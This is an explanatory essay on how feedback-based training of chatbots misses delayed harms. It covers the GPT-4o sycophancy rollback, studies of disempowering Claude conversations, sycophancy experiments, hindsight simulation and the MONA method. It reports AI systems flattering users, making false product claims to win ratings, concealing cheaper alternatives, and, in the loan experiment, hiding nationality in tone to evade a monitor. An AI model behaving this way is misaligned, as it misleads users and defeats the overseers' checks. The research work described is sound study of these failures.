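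Lang and colleagues show that a developer who knows exactly what raters see and believe may still be unable to work out what they value, because different values can lead to the same choices. Allowing for the raters' beliefs produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulated tests, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

The theory concerns events that raters cannot see, and delayed consequences are also invisible to someone judging a reply immediately. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between appearance and reality would disappear if a rater knew precisely how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about the results, though they consider this unrealistic.

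### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had by default. The company began to reverse it on 28 April because the new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

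In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Its later, more detailed account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not report how the update would have behaved without the added signal.

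Before the release, OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the decision for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the test users were also more likely to come back every day, so the update also did better on a slower measure than thumbs-up ratings.

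Many users complained about the flattery immediately after the public release, so the episode is not a clear case of people overlooking a delayed harm. The small test had measured average approval, which can rise even if a minority strongly objects.

Slower harms may have gone largely unnoticed. OpenAI went back to the March version of ChatGPT, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 cases in which a user went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of these users died, and nine went into hospital. We can't tell from these cases how many of the people would have had a crisis anyway, but thumbs-up ratings would be a poor way to find such crises.

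When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from users who were still attached to the model and found its successor cold. About 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o every day, which could be around 100,000 people.

### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for a similar gap between approval and harm in conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They had an AI model classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by their *disempowerment potential*, meaning their potential to lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that the neighbours are spying on them, call the user's partner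 "toxic", or write a message ending the relationship.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions.

The approval figures come from a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 percent of the ratings were thumbs-up. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, the share was higher in conversations where that potential was moderate or severe.

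The researchers also looked for signs that this potential had been realised. Where users seemed to have adopted value judgements that were not their own, or to have acted against their values, approval was well below average. Many of these users expressed regret. In the larger sample, some who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But where users had adopted false beliefs, approval was above average, and most of these users seemed to keep believing what Claude had confirmed.

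The low approval after regretted actions is less informative than it looks, because the classifier only counted an action as a real case if there was evidence that the user blamed it on Claude's influence. People who have just complained about a conversation will naturally rate it badly. Someone who regretted a message the following week and never told Claude would not appear in this group. The result for false beliefs is more informative, because it suggests that people can approve of a conversation that harmed them, even after acting on the advice.

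Higher approval where the potential for harm is greater does not prove that users prefer harmful replies, because Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Users who ask Claude to settle an argument may also differ from those who ask it to fix a program, although the pattern was consistent across topics. Ratings are voluntary, and each applies to a whole conversation. Some users may want to hand over a decision, and they may be right to.

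Approval ratings are also poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose one conversation in 1,300 does severe damage, and every affected user notices and presses thumbs-down. Overall approval would fall only from 79.8 to 79.74 percent. By the formula for comparing two success rates, a developer would need about 2.3 million ratings of each version to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the safer one score higher. If the affected users approve more than average, as those with false beliefs did, the harmful version would score higher even with unlimited ratings.

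A reward model's scores do not necessarily match users' approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and selected replies by score. Selecting more strongly for high scores neither reduced the share of disempowering replies nor raised it substantially. The model therefore did not show the strong preference for such replies that users' ratings might have suggested, but selecting by its scores did not reliably prevent them either.

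The researchers' examples show that it can be hard to tell which reply is harmful. In one, a tired and hungry user with a report due asks the AI to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other also recommends eating first, but asks what sounds more doable. The reward model scored the first reply much higher (0.84 against −0.14), and many people would agree with that ranking.

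### Experiments with flattering and friendly chatbots

Experiments can provide the comparison that ratings lack, because researchers randomly assign people to chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025) ran two experiments on advice about personal conflicts, similar to the example of answers A and B. In one, 804 people imagined being in a dispute where most online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the commenters. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot.

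People rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher for quality in both experiments. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. But they were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28 percent in the imagined disputes and 10 percent in the real ones. They also felt more certain they had been right.

Cheng and colleagues measured these intentions straight after the conversation, so the experiments do not show whether anyone lost a friend. They also deliberately used ambiguous real conflicts, so some participants may have had little to apologise for. Still, a rater comparing the two chatbots on quality would tend to choose the one that made people less willing to reconcile.

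*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study, of 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than those with the neutral one, and this difference grew. They also found the conversations more helpful.

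However, participants in the sycophantic group reported less satisfaction with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory, and participants did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot changed what people compared their friends with. In the neutral group, people felt noticeably better understood by other humans than by the chatbot, but in the sycophantic group this gap almost disappeared.

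In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent of them, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. None of them had used their chosen chatbot for three weeks, so these were foresight judgements of the kind that RLHF uses.

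People may dislike criticism more than they enjoy extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot 3.66 for respect on average and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. But they rated an ordinary chatbot about as highly as the sycophantic ones. A developer who trains on approval may therefore have little reason to make a chatbot more flattering, but would lose approval by making it more candid.

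*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how approval changes with time. The researchers adjusted an AI model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to befriend the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday and rated it after each conversation.

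In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions significantly more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will approve of warm behaviour in the long run.

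Even after a month, the warm versions were rated slightly higher, so a developer who trained only on the last day's ratings would still have favoured them, though by less. Late ratings can correct for novelty, but they still measure how people feel about the chatbot rather than how much it has helped them.

Kirk and colleagues measured wellbeing separately. Despite their appeal, the warm versions had made no detectable difference after four weeks to people's emotional health or to their loneliness and social connections. People who had used a warm version were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future.

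This makes it harder to use return visits as a sign of long-term value. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether people have done what they came for, but that it also tracks whether they return, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. People may also return out of attachment. In Kirk's experiment, 45 percent of participants came to like their chatbot more and to feel sadder about parting from it, while 23 percent came to like it less but still felt sadder about parting. If both groups kept returning, a developer counting daily visits could not tell them apart.

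## Does showing raters the consequences improve the training of AI?

Raters usually cannot wait for the real consequences of a reply, which can take weeks or years to arrive. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating those consequences. In their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, an AI model predicts what would happen to someone who followed the advice, and the rater sees the prediction before judging the reply.

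### Advice from a shop's chatbot

The main test takes place in an imaginary online shop. A customer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and wants the cheapest one that has it. The chatbot knows the features of three televisions, but the customer has to ask about them. The method has four steps:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot and decides which television to buy, if any.
2. An AI model simulates the result, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
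3. The customer, who now knows the result, says whether this chatbot or another shop's gave better service.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons, as in ordinary RLHF.

With immediate feedback, the customer rates the chatbot on the conversation alone, so the chatbot can earn a higher rating by raising false hopes. If it claims that a $1,010 television has 8K resolution, the customer expects a bargain and is pleased with the service. With hindsight, the rating depends on the television the customer gets in the simulation. The chatbot's promises don't affect how that television is simulated, so a bigger promise cannot produce a better result. A false claim can only lead the customer to buy the wrong television and then rate the chatbot lower.

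An imperfect simulator can still reward honest advice. Suppose the chatbot gains 1 point if the television it recommends seems suitable and loses 1 point if it seems unsuitable, and the simulator is wrong one time in ten. Recommending a suitable television then earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, and an unsuitable one earns −0.8. Honest advice earns more on average as long as the simulator is right more than half the time. But this holds only if the errors are random. If the simulator regularly overrates one brand, the chatbot can learn to recommend that brand.

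### Ratings and real results

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters played the customers and simulated the results, so no humans took part in the training. The researchers then measured each customer's *true utility*: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for buying a suitable one, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

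The table shows the results for the smaller chatbot. Under *partial hindsight*, customers learn only about the product they bought.

| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, with the small model as its own simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the customers bought something unsuitable, although nearly all were delighted with the service. A utility of 0.18 is still far from 1, but some customers may have had nothing suitable to buy. The pattern was similar for chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses.

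The training also affected how truthful the models were on other subjects. On one set of tests that check for invented facts, the larger chatbot's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

The researchers then tested two trained versions of the larger chatbot on 200 people. Each person shopped once with one of the chatbots and rated it after deciding what to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. They rated the chatbot again and chose whether to keep or return the product.

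| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A developer who compared the two chatbots on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between them. The ratings correlated significantly with how well customers had actually done only for the second chatbot.

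These effects in real people are large, but shopping for a television suits the method well. The researchers told participants what they needed, and a single fact, available right after the purchase, showed whether the product met that need. Participants didn't have to keep using the television or decide how much weight to give a future harm.

It is also unclear how well the simulated customers stood in for human raters in training. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer every time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true agreement rate of about 75 percent.

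Hindsight about one purchase does not show what the customer could have bought instead. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight named the $950 one as the only suitable choice. The customer bought it, and hindsight about that purchase would have confirmed that the racks were adjustable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may still encourage a chatbot to conceal information about alternatives. In a shop, showing customers all three products would solve the problem. For a patient choosing between two drugs, somebody would also have to simulate a year on the drug that the patient did not take.

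### How far ahead a simulation has to look

Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about simulations that stop too early. It assumes that people care about a discounted sum of rewards, with a discount factor γ, which is computer scientists' name for Samuelson's δ. The simulation shows N steps and leaves out the rest. If the reward at a single step can vary by at most R, the missing steps can change the gap between two options by at most

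error = γ^(N+1)·R/(1 − γ)

A rater who sees the simulated steps therefore prefers the first option with probability between σ(β(gap − error)) and σ(β(gap + error)), where the gap is the true difference in value. As N grows, the error approaches zero and the rater's choice probabilities approach those of a rater who has seen the whole future.

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the maximum error is 36 points after 100 steps, falls below 1 after 458, and is only 0.004 after 1,000. For comparison, two options can differ by at most 100 points over an endless future. If the first 100 steps favour one option by 10 points, the other could still be better by 26. If each step is a week, 100 steps cover almost two years and 458 cover nearly nine.

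These are worst cases. Simulating a single step is enough for choosing a television if only its resolution matters. But a simulation of drug A that stops after six months shows the relief and not the aching joints, which could make a rater more confident in the wrong choice. Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

The theorem also assumes that raters err only at random, so it does not cover raters who underweight later effects or show outcome bias. In the quarrel example, 60 percent of raters pick answer A. If they did so because they failed to foresee the later effects, a simulation showing those effects in full would cut the share to 0.7 percent. If they foresaw the effects but gave them a tenth of their proper weight, the share would stay at 60 percent.

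A simulation has an advantage over real experience because developers can run it many times. Raters who see the results for a thousand simulated patients can judge how likely each outcome is, whereas those who see only one may rate the advice too high or too low because of that patient's luck.

### Asking users again later

Developers can also wait for real events and then ask users to reconsider their ratings. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that does this. It prompted people to rate conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on subjects such as homework, shopping and travel. If they later opened an email on the same subject with similar wording, such as a hotel confirmation, the extension showed them the old conversation and prompted them to rate it again.

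Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. When people changed their minds, they mostly became more critical:

| Rating of the reply | Revised upwards | Revised downwards |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |

People also revised their ratings of harmfulness 15 times, always towards more harmful.

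One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another became more positive after reading several research papers on the conversation's topic. Both had information that a rater judging the reply immediately would have lacked.

The statistical results are much weaker evidence than these examples. Only the change in trust was significant (p = 0.045), and with five kinds of rating, one such result could easily arise by chance. All 29 revisions to the clarity ratings went in the same direction, but the change was not significant, presumably because only a few people made them. No comparison group rated the same conversations twice without a related event in between, so people may simply have become more critical with time. The repeated questions may also have contributed. One participant said the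 questions had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with them.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that an email does not prove that anyone acted on the advice, and that they cannot separate better judgement from hindsight bias. Most of the recorded conversations were about homework, and two days is too short to tell whether a student has learned anything.

### Running the code and checking the sources

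Some consequences appear as soon as a rater tries the answer. Code, for example, can look correct but fail when it runs. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public website where people ask for a program, receive two versions from different AI models, and can run both before choosing. In one example, two models wrote a photo gallery and the code from both looked reasonable, but when users ran it, only one version produced a working, attractive gallery. The site shows the results only once both programs have finished, so that people do not reward a model for being fast.

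The researchers collected 4,731 votes in this way and asked 15 AI models to predict them. Thirteen of the models matched the human votes more often when they were given the programs' output, such as screenshots, as well as the code. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, rose from 54.6 to 63.8 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing among the three possible answers. But the accuracy of one of the other two models fell from 57.3 to 46.8 percent, so additional evidence can also make a judge less accurate.

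The experiment did not compare human raters who ran the code with others who only read it. The AI judges may have agreed more with the voters partly because they now had the same information. Running a program also reveals only its immediate behaviour, so it would not expose a security flaw that an attacker finds next year.

Raters may not use evidence even when it is one click away. *Search Arena* (2025) collected votes on AI answers that cite web pages. Users preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much (coefficient 0.27) as citations that supported the claim (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Many users seem to have treated citations as a sign of quality without reading the sources.

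People who answer scientific questions for a living may read citations more carefully. In *SciArena* (2025), which compares answers based on scientific papers, users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that the judges on that site even preferred fewer citations overall. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points when its number of citations, relative to the other answer, rose by one standard deviation.

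How a developer presents the evidence also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several forms of AI assistance for people checking facts. Showing them only the evidence and search results raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI's own verdict was right, and did not significantly affect it when the verdict was wrong. This was the only form of assistance tested that helped in the first case without doing harm in the second. *Show me the evidence* (2026) similarly found that people relied on wrong advice no more with evidence-based explanations than with no explanation, but it warns that selected evidence could be very persuasive. Simulated futures are also selected, since whoever builds the simulator decides which consequences raters see.

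### Changing what raters know and believe

A more direct approach is to tell raters what the later effects are worth, or teach them to consider those effects. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with short clips of a car on a grid. The car loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal.

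Partial return counts only the points earned in the clip, so a car that collects coins without getting closer to the goal can score higher than one that drives straight towards it. Regret also counts the car's prospects at the end of the clip, so the car that drives towards the goal can still do better on that measure.

The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one of two standards, partial return or regret. They showed some people each clip's partial return or regret, trained others to judge by one of the two, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. The first two methods brought people's preferences close to the chosen standard. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some standards in some settings. In a follow-up experiment, people were trained on one task and had to apply the training to a new one, and the training no longer worked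 for one of the standards. The researchers suspect that the training had tired people out.

People can therefore learn to judge a clip by what it leads to as well as by what happens in it. But a developer can display the regret only if they already know the rewards that RLHF is supposed to discover. Training raters avoids this problem, although somebody still has to decide which standard they should learn. The points in the game also had fixed values, so the experiments could not show whether people would weigh their own future sensibly.

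The value of a first step depends on what happens next, so raters also need a realistic idea of what the AI system will do later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if raters prefer it for that reason, a car that learns from their preferences may drive imperfectly and go over the edge.

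In a simpler version, a safe step earns nothing, and a risky step leads to a second choice that earns 10 points if the system chooses correctly and loses 10 if it does not. If the system chooses correctly with probability q, the risky step is worth 20q − 10 points on average. A rater who believes q is 0.9 values the risky step at 8 points and recommends it. If q is really 0.3, the risky step is worth −4 points, and the rater should have recommended the safe step.

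Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from such a mistake. Suppose a rater's estimate of the value of one action differs by m points from the estimate that would lead to the best trained system. Under simplifying assumptions, including raters who choose without noise, the trained system loses at most m/(1 − γ) points because of the mistake. With γ = 0.99, the system could lose 100 points from an error of 1 point, but only if it faces the same choice at every step.

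In one study, researchers significantly changed human raters' preferences by changing what the raters believed about the system's abilities. Their computer experiments also showed that assuming the system is perfect often leads to worse training.

Raters of advice also have to predict whether people will follow it. A strict exercise plan may be best for patients who follow it every day but useless for those who give up after a week. A rater who assumes that patients will follow the plan perfectly will choose the strict one. A simulation that accounts for how patients usually behave could correct this mistake, if developers have good data on that behaviour.

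### The case for approval in advance

Some researchers think that AI systems should not learn from hindsight judgements. A system judged by its results has an incentive to produce whatever results people will later approve of, and one way to do this is to change what they approve of. Suppose a chatbot persuades the patient on drug A that aching joints are a sign of healing. A year later, the patient knows how much the joints ache and still rates the advice highly. Before starting treatment, the patient would have rejected a plan that included being talked into this belief.

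Here the patient sees the outcome correctly but the chatbot has changed how they value it, which differs from raising false hopes about a television. The experiments by Liang and colleagues could not detect such a change, because the researchers had fixed what each customer needed. Real users may not correct such errors later either. Sharma and colleagues found Claude users who had acted on false beliefs, and most of them still held those beliefs, so asking them for a second rating would probably have produced another favourable one.

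Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method of training that relies on approval in advance. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it. Under their method, *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, the system maximises only

reward for this action = immediate reward + approval

The overseer bases the approval on an estimate of how much the action will help later, without seeing the consequences. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only from steps that make sense to the overseer. It has no incentive to prepare a trick that will work several steps later, because later steps add nothing to the reward for the current action.

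In one experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to accept or reject them. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and its decisions became more accurate than they could have been without nationality. With the new method, its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

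The researchers then replaced the advance approval with a simulation. A frozen model finished each application, and the model being trained received approval based on how accurate the final decision was. It soon began to hide nationality in its tone again. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a concrete way that hindsight feedback like that of Liang and colleagues can fail.

The score in this experiment counted accurate decisions but left out the rule against using nationality. This caused a problem even though the simulation did not mislead anyone about the outcome. Hindsight simulation is therefore risky when the score omits something people care about, which gets more likely as the consequences become more complicated. Even in the shop, partial hindsight left out the cheaper dishwasher.

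Approval in advance also has a drawback, because a system trained this way cannot learn an excellent plan that its overseers fail to understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by AlphaGo, an AI system that plays the board game Go. Top players thought the move was a blunder until it helped win the game. They do not recommend the method for current systems, but intend it for future ones whose strategies people can no longer follow.

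It also does nothing about single replies that please people and harm them later. Farquhar and colleagues say this explicitly about sycophancy, the kind of problem Liang and colleagues set out to solve. If most overseers approve of answer A in the quarrel, the system learns to give answer A.

The method's safety thus depends on how well people foresee consequences. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small game by adding random errors to the overseer's estimates. More accurate estimates gave better results, but even with large errors the system could perform well without cheating if it was allowed to plan a limited number of steps ahead. However, people's errors about delayed effects are often not random. Most of the Harvard students underrated active learning, and the equivalent in the drug example would be a panel of doctors that consistently approves of drug A.

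Overseers can put in more time and effort than ordinary raters. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that they could use prediction markets or whole research projects to decide what to approve. Overseers could also look at predicted consequences, as long as they judge these for themselves. In one hybrid scheme, a model learns from past cases to predict what an action will lead to. Before the action is taken, people it has not influenced decide whether they want that future. For drug A, records of earlier patients would give them a good idea of the aches. If the predicted future had unfamiliar technology and customs, they might have little to judge it by except whether the people in it seemed happy, and a system could make those people seem happy by manipulating them.
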